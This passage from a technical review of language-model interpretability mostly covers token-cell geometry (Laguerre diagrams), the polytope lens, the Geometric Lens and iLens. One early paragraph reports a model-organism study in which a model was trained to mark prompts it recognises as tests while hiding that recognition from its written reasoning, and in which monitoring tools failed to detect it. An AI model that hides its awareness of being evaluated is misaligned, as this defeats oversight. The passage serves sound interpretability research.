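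*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the oracle's tendency to answer "No". On the paper's version of this task, the original oracle was right 50% of the time but had an AUC of 0.83, so its scores for "Yes" and "No" contained information that its answers did not show. This is a good reason to prefer AUC, but the tendency to answer "No" can't explain the earlier result, which was already measured by AUC.

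Their improved oracle learns from the model's own reasoning, using questions about what comes next that are hard to answer from the preceding text. It also reads five layers at once. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The oracle still often makes things up, but asking repeatedly helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases.

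Another test suggests that the problem also affects methods that don't produce sentences. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises a prompt as a test, while leaving that recognition out of its written reasoning. The sign labels something the model represents but doesn't put into words. They built linear probes, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle on the original model and applied them before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted the sign, although the model was responding to conspicuous cues in the prompts.

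## How the output layer divides hidden space into one region per token

Region-based methods need a way to divide the vector space into regions that stand for concepts. The output layer of every language model already provides one such division, since it groups all possible final hidden states by their highest-scoring token.

The idea that concepts are regions is older than language models. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a concept is a convex region of a "conceptual space", whose dimensions describe the things it applies to, such as hue and brightness for colours. A region is convex if every point between two of its members also belongs to it, so a shade between two reds is also red. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), which works with a formal version of the theory, gives two of his reasons for convexity, namely evidence on how people divide up colours and the fact that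 convex regions are relatively easy to learn. Others have since studied convexity in neural networks, for example in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023).

A Voronoi diagram is a simple way to get convex regions. It uses one point, called a site, for each concept and assigns every other point to the nearest site. The points nearer to site A than to site B all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Cutting the space along the boundary between A and each other site leaves A's cell, which is convex because flat cuts always leave a convex piece.

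### From the highest score to the nearest centre

The output layer also makes flat cuts. Write $x$ for the normalised final state, $u_j$ for the unembedding row of token $j$, and $b_j$ for its bias, the constant that some models add to each score. Token $j$ beats token $k$ when

$$(u_j-u_k)\cdot x + b_j - b_k > 0$$

and this holds on one side of a flat boundary. The states at which $j$ beats every other token make up its token cell.

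Token cells generally don't form a Voronoi diagram, but they do form a Laguerre diagram (or power diagram), in which each site has a centre $c_j$ and a weight $\nu_j$. A point belongs to the site with the smallest value of

$$\|x-c_j\|^2-\nu_j$$

Raising a site's weight enlarges its cell and shrinks its neighbours' cells. If all weights are equal, the result is an ordinary Voronoi diagram. When $\nu_j$ is positive, the value above is the squared length of a tangent from $x$ to the sphere of radius $\sqrt{\nu_j}$ around the centre, for any $x$ outside that sphere.

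Ma and Wolfinger apply this to language models by choosing

$$c_j=\tfrac12 u_j,\qquad \nu_j=b_j+\tfrac14\|u_j\|^2$$

Expanding the square shows why this works:

$$\|x-\tfrac12u_j\|^2-b_j-\tfrac14\|u_j\|^2=\|x\|^2-(u_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

The bracket on the right is the token's logit, and $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every token. So the token whose site has the smallest value always has the highest logit.

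The underlying structure comes from *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019), which studies networks in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions and proves that the regions where each function is largest form a power diagram. It uses different centres and weights, which are $u_j$ and $2b_j+\|u_j\|^2$ in the present notation. The expression then becomes $\|x\|^2-2(u_j\cdot x+b_j)$, which is smallest for the same token. The model therefore determines the cells, but the centres and weights are partly a matter of choice. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses the same cells to study how fine-tuning damages a model's abilities.

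### Three tokens in a plane

The toy model from the earlier sections has the rows $(2,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,2)$ for "France" and $(1,1)$ for "the", and no bias. Suppose "the" has the longer row $(1.5,1.5)$ instead. The table shows the calculation for the point $x=(1,\,0.4)$.

| Token | Centre | Weight | Squared distance | Squared distance minus weight | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0.16 | −0.84 | 2.0 |
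| "France" | $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| "the" | $(0.75,0.75)$ | 1.125 | 0.185 | −0.94 | 2.1 |

The centre of "Paris" is nearest to $x$, but $x$ falls in the region for "the" because "the" has a larger weight. The last two columns add up to $\|x\|^2=1.16$ in every row, as the equation requires.

"The" has a higher logit than "Paris" where $x_2>x_1/3$ and a higher logit than "France" where $x_1>x_2/3$. Its cell is therefore a wedge of about 53 degrees around the upward diagonal, and the other two tokens get about 153 degrees each. All three wedges start at the origin. In any model whose output layer has no bias, each token cell is a cone from the origin, because multiplying $x$ by a positive number multiplies every logit by that number and leaves their order unchanged. Only the direction of a state determines which cell it is in, so the difference between treating concepts as directions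 and treating them as regions is smaller here than it sounds.

States in the same cell need not have much in common. At $x=(-0.2,-1.4)$ the logits are −0.4 for "Paris", −2.8 for "France" and −2.4 for "the". "Paris" gets a probability of 82% even though the state points slightly away from its row, because the state points away from the other two rows much more strongly. Token cells are convex, as Gärdenfors wanted, but unlike his regions they group states by which token has the highest logit rather than by resemblance.

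### Tokens without a cell

With its original row $(1,1)$, "the" has the logit $x_1+x_2$. This is the average of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, the logits of "Paris" and "France", so it can tie with them but never exceed both. "The" therefore has no cell, and it came second in both rows of the toy model's first table.

The same can happen in a real model. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, provided the model has no bias. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that this affects every word whose row lies inside the convex hull of all the rows, the smallest convex set that contains them. They looked for such words in small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions. Their approximate test flagged about 2,000 to 6,200 words per model, fewer in the larger models. They then compared the 500 flagged words and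 the 500 other words with the highest peak probabilities in the training text. In one 50-dimensional model, these peaks averaged 0.004% for flagged words and 44.3% for the others. In a stronger 200-dimensional model, the averages were 40.0% and 97.3%.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked larger models with an exact method that also handles biases. They search for a hidden state at which a given token scores highest, starting from the token's row of the output matrix. If another token scores higher there, they reflect the point across the boundary between the two tokens and try again. After too many failed attempts, they use linear programming to look for the largest ball that fits in the token's region. If no ball fits, the token is unreachable.

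Grivas and colleagues found no unreachable tokens in the seven language models they checked, including GPT-2 and BERT. The quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, nearly all of which were noise or single characters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code on two more language models and found none. A row is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others when there are more dimensions. With 10,000 random rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions, and current language models have thousands.

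A bias can give a cell to an otherwise unreachable token. At the origin all the inner products are zero, so the token with the largest bias has the highest logit. In the toy model, a bias of 0.5 for "the" makes it the top token in the strip where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by less than 0.5. But with a bias, the top token depends on the state's length as well as its direction, and Grivas and colleagues warn that some cells may lie where the network never produces a state. Even without a bias, a token can have a cell that no prompt leads to.

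The arrangement of rows also depends on the model's random initial weights. Grivas and colleagues examined three Chinese–English translation models that differed only in the random seed used to set those weights. Their quick search could not determine whether 8 tokens were reachable in one model, 3 in another and 366 in the third, although the exact test then found that all of them were. This fits Tuomi's finding that the top tokens for the same distinction differ between networks with different initial weights.

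### Lenses in terms of cells

The logit lens's top token identifies the output layer's region that contains the normalised hidden state. In this sense the logit lens, the oldest lens, is a region-based method that uses the output layer's regions at every layer.

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first multiply the state by a matrix $M$, and the tuned lens also adds a constant $m$. In a model without an output bias, the final normalisation then divides all the scores by the same positive number, so the order of the tokens depends only on

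$$u_j\cdot(Mh_\ell+m)=(M^\top u_j)\cdot h_\ell+u_j\cdot m$$

This is the score from an output layer with rows $M^\top u_j$ and biases $u_j\cdot m$. The lens therefore pulls the token cells back into another Laguerre diagram in the space of layer $\ell$, with centres $\tfrac12M^\top u_j$. Balestriero and colleagues use the same transposed matrix to carry centres back through the layers of their networks.

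For the Jacobian lens, the pulled-back rows are the J-lens vectors, and the cells are cones because $m$ is zero. The constant in the tuned lens acts as a bias for each token, so two hidden states that point in the same direction but differ in length can have different top tokens. This can't happen under the other two lenses.

Cells also explain why the logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave different results for the state $(7,-1)$ in the earlier quarter-turn example. The Jacobian lens turns the row for "France" into $(2,0)$ and the row for "Paris" into $(0,-2)$, so the state falls in the cell of "France" instead of that of "Paris". The lenses differ only in where they place the boundaries, and the output layer does not determine which boundaries are right for an earlier layer. To address this, Ma and Wolfinger replace the single matrix with the model's own remaining layers, run in a self-only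 pass.

Pulling cells back can also make some disappear. If $M$ replaces both entries of a state with their average, the rows for "Paris" and "France" both become $(1,1)$, so the two tokens always get equal logits. A lens whose matrix discards some directions may therefore be unable to rank a token first at a given layer, even if the model can output that token.

Naming the cell also keeps only the top token in the lens's ranking and discards the rest. At the point in the table above, "the" leads "Paris" by only 0.1, yet the state is labeled simply as "the". Intermediate concepts often rank among the top ten tokens without coming first, so the ranked list is more useful than the cell for many purposes.

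### Cells as concepts, unions as categories

Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as a token's cell and a category as a union of cells. This definition is exact and requires only the model's weights. One cell can belong to several categories, as "cat" does to both "pet" and "mammal". But the definition inherits the problems of tokens. Ma and Wolfinger point out that the token "dog" can also begin the word "dogma", so its cell includes states in which the model is about to write that word.

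A union of convex sets also need not be convex, and convexity was the property that motivated the use of regions. In the version of the toy model where "the" has a cell, $(1.4,\,0.2)$ lies in the cell of "Paris" and $(0.2,\,1.4)$ lies in the cell of "France". The point halfway between them, $(0.8,\,0.8)$, lies in the cell of "the", so the category of place names has a gap in the middle.

A flat boundary can still separate some categories, and Ma and Wolfinger give a condition for this that linear programming can check. Their condition requires a gap of positive width between the two categories. In a model without a bias, all cells meet at the origin, so no two categories have such a gap, and the condition fails even when each category is a single token, such as "dog" and "cat". The condition is useful only if it is relaxed to allow a gap of zero.

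Their experiment tests something simpler, which is whether a linear classifier can tell words of two categories apart when each word is a single vector. They took words for animals, plants, events and cognition from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. In each of 500 runs, they drew the same number of words from each of two categories (for example, 40 animals and 40 plants), trained the classifier on 60% of them and tested it on the rest.

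The table gives the error rates for three ways of representing a word. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) uses the first, which whitens the unembedding rows by subtracting the average row and rescaling the space so that the rows vary equally in all directions. The second uses final hidden states, following *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. The third is based on the centres and weights of the Laguerre diagram.

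| Model | Categories | Whitened rows | Hidden states | Laguerre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Animals, plants | 12.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| Phi-2 | Events, cognition | 21.3% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Animals, plants | 8.7% | 14.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Events, cognition | 21.8% | 22.6% | 20.6% |
| Pythia-70M | Animals, plants | 16.7% | 19.6% | 17.9% |
| Pythia-70M | Events, cognition | 24.1% | 25.1% | 19.3% |
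| Gemma-3-270M | Animals, plants | 10.1% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Events, cognition | 23.7% | 24.2% | 19.8% |

When the researchers mixed the two categories at random, every method had an error rate of about 50%. The Laguerre representation did best on events and cognition in all four models, but it did best on animals and plants only in Phi-2. Its advantage there was one percentage point, or about a third of a word in a test set of 32 words.

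Laguerre weights probably explain little of the improvement in category separation that Ma and Wolfinger attribute to them. Their paper represents each cell by the number $\|c_j\|^2-\nu_j$, which equals $-b_j$. The Gemma and Pythia models have no output bias, so this number is zero for every token and a classifier couldn't separate categories with it alone. The classifier must have received more, most likely the cell's centre with this number as an extra coordinate. That coordinate would still be constant in Gemma and Pythia, so any advantage there would come from using the rows without whitening. The extra coordinate could have helped only in Phi-2, which has an output bias.

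### The domination score

Ma and Wolfinger also use the weights to look for hierarchies, such as the fact that a dog is a kind of animal. They define how far token $j$ dominates token $k$ as

$$D(j\to k)=\nu_j-\nu_k-\|c_j-c_k\|^2$$

For the token "Dogs" in Phi-2, the score identifies "puppy" and "barking" as more specific and "Pets" and "Animals" as more general. Distance between centres cannot make this distinction because it is the same in both directions. The paper also states a theorem that if $D(j\to k)$ is positive, the cell of $k$ lies inside the cell of $j$.

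The theorem is false. The objections below are not from published work, but readers can check them against the paper's definitions. The cells of a Laguerre diagram do not overlap, because at most one token can score higher than all others for a given state. Therefore, only an empty cell can lie inside another.

The toy model gives a concrete counterexample if "the" has the row $(0.9,0.9)$. The score of "Paris" over "the" is then

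$$D=1-0.405-0.505=0.09$$

This is positive, so the theorem implies that every state in the cell of "the" also belongs to "Paris". But at $x=(-1,-1)$ the logits are −2 for "Paris", −2 for "France" and −1.8 for "the", so the state belongs only to "the".

The last step of the proof in the paper's appendix is wrong. The proof compares the two tokens only at the centre $c_k$, where the squared distance to $k$ minus its weight is smallest. If $j$ has a smaller value there, the proof concludes that $j$ has the smaller value everywhere in the cell of $k$, which doesn't follow. The difference between the two values is a linear function of $x$, so unless the centres coincide, it changes sign across a flat boundary, and the comparison at $c_k$ doesn't carry over to the other side.

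Substituting the definitions of the centres and weights shows what the score does measure:

$$D(j\to k)=\left(u_j\cdot\tfrac12u_k+b_j\right)-\left(u_k\cdot\tfrac12u_k+b_k\right)$$

The score is the logit of $j$ minus the logit of $k$ at the centre of $k$. A positive score means that the centre of $k$ lies outside the cell of $k$. This can happen in any power diagram with unequal weights, as *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) also notes. In the example, the centre of "the" is $(0.45,0.45)$, where "Paris" and "France" tie for the highest logit.

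Adding the same vector $a$ to every unembedding row also changes the score, even though it doesn't affect the model's predictions. Every logit changes by the same amount, $a\cdot x$, so their order and the probabilities stay the same, but $D(j\to k)$ changes by $\tfrac12a\cdot(u_j-u_k)$. With $a=(0,3)$, the score of "Paris" over "the" falls from 0.09 to −1.26 and the score of "the" over "Paris" rises from −1.10 to 0.25, which reverses the supposed hierarchy. Whitening the rows first would avoid this, because it subtracts the average row.

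Ma and Wolfinger motivate the score with spheres, where one sphere can contain another even though cells cannot. This doesn't justify the score in a model without a bias. Each token's sphere then has centre $\tfrac12u_j$ and radius $\tfrac12\|u_j\|$, so its surface passes through the origin. One such sphere can contain another only if the two tokens' rows point in exactly the same direction.

Regions can represent a hierarchy if they can overlap. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis*, Xiong represents an attribute such as "can fly" by a half-space, defined by a direction and a threshold. A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Each added attribute makes the region smaller, so the region for "dog" can lie inside the region for "animal".

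### How well does the score find hierarchies?

The score doesn't measure containment, but it could still be useful as a statistic. In the larger test, Ma and Wolfinger computed the score of a category's name over each of its members, such as "animal" over "dog". They then subtracted the name's average score over random tokens and counted a positive difference as correct. The table gives the share of correct results, with the paper's "random" baseline in brackets.

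| Model | Animal | Plant | Event | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 73.3% (50.6%) | 88.4% (51.6%) | 72.4% (51.6%) | 58.7% (51.1%) |
| Pythia-70M | 92.5% (54.0%) | 90.2% (53.8%) | 55.8% (54.4%) | 45.2% (53.8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.7% (57.9%) | 61.2% (57.7%) | 74.8% (57.0%) | 65.0% (57.8%) |
| Gemma-3-270M | 96.1% (48.0%) | 95.1% (45.9%) | 98.2% (47.0%) | 95.4% (45.9%) |

Some of these results are far above the baseline, especially in Gemma-3-270M, while two are below it. Xiong's method scored between 34% and 57% and did worse in 15 of the 16 comparisons. This was not a fair test, because the method needs a list of attributes for each category and the original lists are not public, so Ma and Wolfinger substituted principal components of the word vectors. They suggest that this may be why the method performed close to chance.

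The results are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how the "random" baseline was computed, and the only test words it describes are true members of the category. A scoring method that classified every word as a kind of animal would get 100% on a test with only true members.

Word frequency could also account for part of the result. The two scores for a pair of words differ by

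$$D(j\to k)-D(k\to j)=2(\nu_j-\nu_k)$$

Without a bias, this is half the difference between the squared lengths of their rows, so which of two words appears more general depends only on which has the longer row. Demeter and colleagues note that infrequent words often have shorter rows, and specific words such as "stoat" are usually rarer than general ones such as "animal". Subtracting the average over random tokens does not remove the effect, because a member with an unusually short row still gets a higher score. The score also rises with the inner product of the two rows, so it probably reflects both relatedness and frequency.

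### Geometry that random words also have

A similar problem has already arisen in work on whitened rows. Park and colleagues derived how concept hierarchies should look after whitening. For instance, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Categories should form polytopes (flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids) with one concept at each corner. They tested more than 900 WordNet concepts and reported that Gemma and LLaMA-3 models match these predictions.

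Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on word lists that should not show this structure. The vectors for joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random, unrelated words also produced perpendicular vectors and polytopes, as did animal categories in an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

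They explain this by the number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $n$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. For the Gemma model, $n$ is 2,048 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular, and whitening brings the rows even closer to perpendicular. Polytopes arise just as easily, because a random point in so many dimensions almost never falls inside the convex hull of a modest number of others. This is also why unreachable tokens are so rare. Golechha and colleagues' results mean that the observed shapes are not evidence for Park and colleagues' theory, though they do not show that the theory is wrong.

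Any unembedding matrix, even a random one, divides hidden space into convex token cells, and a flat boundary separates any two of them. The convexity and flat boundaries follow from choosing the token with the highest linear score, so they can't show that a model has organised its concepts meaningfully.

The separation experiment is more informative. A linear classifier can fit 48 training words in Phi-2's 2,560 dimensions whatever their labels, but the error rates here are for words it had not seen, and mixing the categories raised them to 50%. The unembedding rows therefore carry information about whether a word names an animal or a plant. The domination score lacks a comparable control. One could replace "animal" with an unrelated word whose row has the same norm, and check whether it appears to dominate "dog" and "cat" just as often.

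## Regions inside the network and the self-only pass

The output layer's token cells apply only to final states. Assigning a state from layer 10 to a cell requires knowing what final state the remaining layers would produce from it. Those layers have their own geometry, which is simplest in networks that use ReLU.

### How a ReLU network divides its input

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $w\cdot x+b$, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is therefore zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and positive on the other. On each side, the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant. A layer of these neurons divides input space along one flat boundary per neuron, and the whole layer is affine within each resulting region.

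A new toy model shows this with a single neuron. Its hidden states have two entries, which are the scores of "France" and "Paris". Its last layer has no attention, only an MLP that adds to "Paris" when "France" is strong enough:

$$F(h_1,h_2)=(h_1,h_2)+(0,3)\,\max(0,\,h_1-1)$$

Where $h_1$ is below 1, the neuron is off and the state passes through unchanged. Where $h_1$ is above 1, the layer's output is $(h_1,\;h_2+3h_1-3)$. These are the layer's two linear regions. The layer's output doesn't jump at the boundary, because the neuron's output is zero there. Raising $h_1$ from 0.99 to 1.01 adds only 0.03 to the score of "Paris".

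In a deeper network, a later neuron's boundary is flat within each piece made by the earlier layers and can bend where it crosses from one piece into another. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing one pattern of active neurons form a convex polytope, which may extend to infinity. Once the pattern is fixed, the input to every neuron is an affine function of the network's input, so the condition for a neuron to be on or off is a linear inequality. The points that satisfy a set of linear inequalities form a convex set.

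With $N$ neurons there are at most $2^N$ patterns, though geometry rules many out. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven pieces, not eight. A linear region can contain several polytopes. If switching a neuron on doesn't change the network's output, the polytopes on both sides of that neuron's boundary belong to the same linear region, which then need not be convex.

### The polytope lens

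Black, Sharkey and colleagues used this geometry to interpret language models in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Other researchers had already grouped activation patterns in a small digit-recognition network, but most interpretability research dealt with single neurons or directions.

Black and colleagues were responding to a weakness of directions, which is that two hidden states pointing in the same direction can produce different predictions. In a purely linear network, doubling a hidden state would double every score and leave the top answer unchanged, but this doesn't always hold in a network with ReLU neurons. When they scaled up an image classifier's hidden state for a photo of a cougar, the prediction changed to a cheetah. In the toy model, the state $(0.9,\,0.5)$ gives "France". Doubling it to $(1.8,\,1.0)$ keeps the direction the same, but the model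 turns the doubled state into $(1.8,\,3.4)$ and gives "Paris".

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of neighbouring polytopes. Two polytopes that share a boundary usually differ in whether one neuron is on, so they tend to transform their inputs in similar ways. To compare polytopes, the researchers gave each one a code with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive neuron in a chosen range of layers. They tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and tested some of these on GPT-2 small as well.

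The first was that states with similar codes should share a meaning. Clustering the codes from GPT-2 produced recognisable groups. An early-layer group contained "http" and "https", and a later one contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. However, directions found with a standard factorisation method also mostly had a single meaning, so this result doesn't favour polytopes over directions.

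They also expected more boundaries between different classes than within one class. To measure the density of boundaries, they counted the neurons whose on/off state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the two hidden states. The density was slightly higher for images of different classes. This difference was statistically significant, grew towards the output, and did not appear in an untrained network.

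Finally, they were only partly right to expect the prediction to change where a scaled state crosses many boundaries. Boundaries were dense between a typical state and the origin, but when the researchers scaled states up, the prediction often changed where there were few.

Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gains justify working with exponentially many polytopes instead of directions. They also did not settle how to extend the idea to attention, which multiplies quantities from different positions.

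### A transformer with one token

Ma and Wolfinger deal with attention by starting with an input of a single token. The attention weights have to sum to 1, and there is only one position to attend to, so its weight is 1 whatever the queries and keys are. If $W_{OV}$ stands for the sum of all the heads' matrices, a layer without normalisation computes

$$m=h+W_{OV}\,h,\qquad h'=m+\mathrm{MLP}(m)$$

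The first step is linear. The second is piecewise linear if the MLP uses ReLU, since adding the input back to a piecewise-linear function keeps it piecewise linear. A chain of such steps is also piecewise linear, so at every layer, the remaining layers divide the space of hidden states into linear regions.

Write $G_\ell(h)$ for the token scores that result from running the state $h$ on its own through all the layers after $\ell$. Ma and Wolfinger label the region that contains $h$ with the top token:

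$$C_\ell(h)=\arg\max_v\; G_\ell(h)_v$$

As a state passes through the layers on its own, its label stays the same, because every later version of it leads to the same final scores. Many regions at one layer can map into the same region at the next. Ma and Wolfinger therefore picture the regions as one tree per token, with the token's cell in the output layer as the root.

### The Geometric Lens

In a longer prompt, attention also brings in information from earlier positions. For a single head, the difference from the one-token case is

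$$\delta_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}h_s-W_{OV}h_t=\sum_{s<t}A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,(h_s-h_t)$$

The second form follows because the weights sum to 1. A head that attends from "is" to "France" adds a share of what it copies from "France" and removes the same share of what it would have copied from "is". The differences from several heads add up.

Ma and Wolfinger treat $\delta_t$ as a jump that moves the state from one region to another, possibly in a different token's tree. The state then continues through the same fixed network until the next jump. In their illustration, the token "is" on its own leads to "a", but in "The capital of France is", attention moves the state at "is" into a region that leads to "Paris". In later layers, a jump may leave the label unchanged, which they take as a sign that the model is settling on its answer.

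The Geometric Lens sets $\delta_t$ to zero in all the remaining layers. In every head, the position then has a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on all others. The state runs through to the output layer, and the top token is the reading. This self-only pass therefore removes the contributions of other positions and also raises the position's weight on itself.

The lens's reading can therefore change from one layer to the next only if attention has brought in information from earlier positions. The first position in a text has no earlier positions to attend to, so the lens gives the model's final prediction there at every layer. A plot by Ma and Wolfinger shows this for "The capital of France is", where the path for "The" is a single point.

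The Geometric Lens also skips any step that MLPs carry out without further information from other positions. In the toy model, the state $(2,1)$ has a higher score for "France", so the logit lens gives "France". The last layer turns this state into $(2,4)$, so the Geometric Lens gives "Paris". If a real model gathers the country and the fact that the question is about a capital at one position, and its MLPs then work out the capital, the Geometric Lens will show the capital as soon as this information has arrived and may never show the country.

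### iLens

Banayeeanzade and colleagues came to the same self-only pass for a different reason. They wanted to use the model's nonlinear layers without picking up information from an inspection prompt, as a Patchscope can.

In iLens, a mask sets the attention scores for all other positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the position itself gets a weight of exactly 1. With the model and settings fixed, the prompt can affect the reading only through the chosen state. Information that earlier layers moved into that state remains available, so a state at "Louvre" may still reflect earlier words.

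Some recent models, including the Qwen3.5 series, have layers that carry a running summary of earlier tokens instead of computing the usual attention weights. For these layers, the researchers run the state as a sequence of length one with an empty memory. They checked their implementations by confirming that each isolated layer gives the same result as the model's own layer on a one-token sequence.

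The method has an optional further step. The last layers of a model tend to turn states into predictions of the next token, which can hide intermediate concepts, so iLens can weaken what those layers add. If $w_k$ is the strength of layer $k$, and normalisation before each step is left out as before, the layer computes

$$u=v+w_k\,W_{OV}\,v,\qquad v'=u+w_k\,\mathrm{MLP}(u)$$

By default, $w_k$ is 1 for the first 80% of the layers and then falls linearly to 0.01 at the last layer. In a 40-layer model, for example, $w_k$ is about 0.5 at layer 36.

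Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this choice on 18 language models. On prompts with misspelt words and on two-step factual questions, weakening the late layers made the expected concept easier to find, while leaving them at full strength gave better predictions of the next token. No single threshold was best on every task, and the exact shape of the decline mattered little.

The iLens experiments also varied which part of a layer to weaken. The main measure was how often the expected concept ranked among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. On text, weakening attention and MLPs together gave the best average, 22.5%. On images, weakening only the MLPs did slightly better than weakening both, with 59.2% against 57.1%. Setting both to zero in all the remaining layers turns iLens into the logit lens, which generally did worse.

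### Where the two methods coincide

If the late layers stay at full strength, iLens and the Geometric Lens compute the same token scores from the same state. They use the same attention weights, MLPs and output layer, and neither needs training or a second prompt. At the last layer nothing remains to run, so both become the logit lens.

With its default settings, iLens weakens the late layers and can give a different top token from the Geometric Lens. The toy model's MLP is in its last layer, where $w_k$ is 0.01, so the MLP turns $(2,1)$ into $(2,\,1.03)$ instead of $(2,4)$. As a result, iLens gives "France" where the Geometric Lens gives "Paris". Weakening the late layers also changes the function whose regions define the labels, so the top token under default iLens is no longer a region label in Ma and Wolfinger's sense.

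The layer numbers in the two papers may not match. Ma and Wolfinger start the self-only pass with the state that enters layer $\ell$, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues start with the state that leaves it. A comparison at "layer 20" could therefore involve two different states.

The two papers differ more in their claims than in their computations. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that iLens measures whether isolated computation can recover a concept from a state. Ma and Wolfinger say that the label of a state's region is the ground truth for what that state means. They point out that the tuned lens depends on its training text and Patchscopes depends on the choice of prompt, whereas the trained model alone determines the regions and their labels.

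### One linear region can have several labels

The idea that each linear region has one label is a problem for the ground-truth argument. In the toy model, $(2,1)$ and $(1.1,\,0)$ lie in the same linear region, since both have $h_1$ above 1, but the first becomes $(2,4)$ and gives "Paris", while the second becomes $(1.1,\,0.3)$ and gives "France". Ma and Wolfinger define the label as a property of the region, but their formula computes it from the individual state, so two states in one region can get different labels.

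One can fix this by cutting each linear region again wherever the top token changes, so that each piece has one label. Ma and Wolfinger do this in their drawing of a small ReLU network, which includes the boundaries between classes. But the linear regions then no longer help define the reading, because all the pieces labelled "Paris" together make up the decision region of "Paris", the set of states from which a self-only pass ends in that token.

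Decision regions inside the network also lack the simple shape of the output layer's token cells. In the toy model, "Paris" wins where

$$h_2>h_1\ \text{ if } h_1\le 1,\qquad h_2>3-2h_1\ \text{ if } h_1>1$$

The states $(0,\,0.5)$ and $(2,0)$ both satisfy this, but their midpoint, $(1,\,0.25)$, does not, and it gives "France". So a single neuron is enough to make the decision region of "Paris" non-convex, even though both token cells in the output layer are convex. The region then lacks the property that made regions attractive as a model of concepts.

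### Smooth functions and normalisation

Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU or Swish instead of ReLU. These functions curve almost everywhere, so there is generally no region on which the network is exactly linear. Ma and Wolfinger propose replacing each smooth function with a small ReLU network that approximates it. If the approximation is close enough, the final scores change by less than a chosen amount $\varepsilon$ for every input in a given dataset.

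Many different ReLU networks can approximate the same smooth model. For example, a curve can be approximated by ten straight segments or by a thousand, and the segments can meet at different points. Each choice gives different linear regions, so the smooth model's weights don't determine a single set of regions. In MLPs that multiply two quantities, replacing only the Swish function with straight segments would leave a quadratic function on each piece, so the ReLU network has to approximate the product as well.

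Normalisation causes a similar problem. In the toy model from the earlier sections, RMSNorm turns $(7,1)$ into $(1.4,\,0.2)$ and $(1,7)$ into $(0.2,\,1.4)$. The midpoint of the two results is $(0.8,\,0.8)$, but the midpoint of the original states is $(4,4)$, which RMSNorm turns into $(1,1)$. RMSNorm is therefore not affine, since an affine function preserves midpoints.

Ma and Wolfinger reply that RMSNorm only rescales a state and so preserves the region it belongs to. This is right for a single MLP without bias terms, because rescaling a state by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any neuron's input. It fails over several layers, because each layer computes its update from the normalised state but adds it to the state before normalisation. If the original state is twice as long, the update stays the same size and makes up a smaller part of the sum, so the sum passed to the next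 layer points in a different direction. As a result, the boundaries of later neurons are generally curved.

Neither problem affects the lens as a procedure. The lens runs the model's actual functions without constructing the ReLU approximation, so its decision regions exist in any model. The theory adds linear regions, which exist only approximately in most current models.

### Attention forced onto one position

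A self-only pass also puts the model in an unusual condition. In ordinary runs, many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, a pattern called an attention sink. The head's output for the first token is often small, so attending to it lets the head add almost nothing. If such a head gives the current position a weight of 0.05, a self-only pass raises that weight to 1, and the nearly inactive head adds twenty times as much of $W_{OV}h_t$.

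Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that a weight of 1 on one position is still a valid weighted average, so each head's output stays within the range its inputs allow. They acknowledge that this alone doesn't guarantee that later states resemble those of an ordinary run.

During training, the model never had to process a state from the middle of a sentence in isolation from layer 15 onwards. Every model does perform a self-only pass when it processes the first token of a text, which gives the method some support. But the first token's state often has an unusually large norm, so later layers may be adapted to a kind of state that occurs only there.

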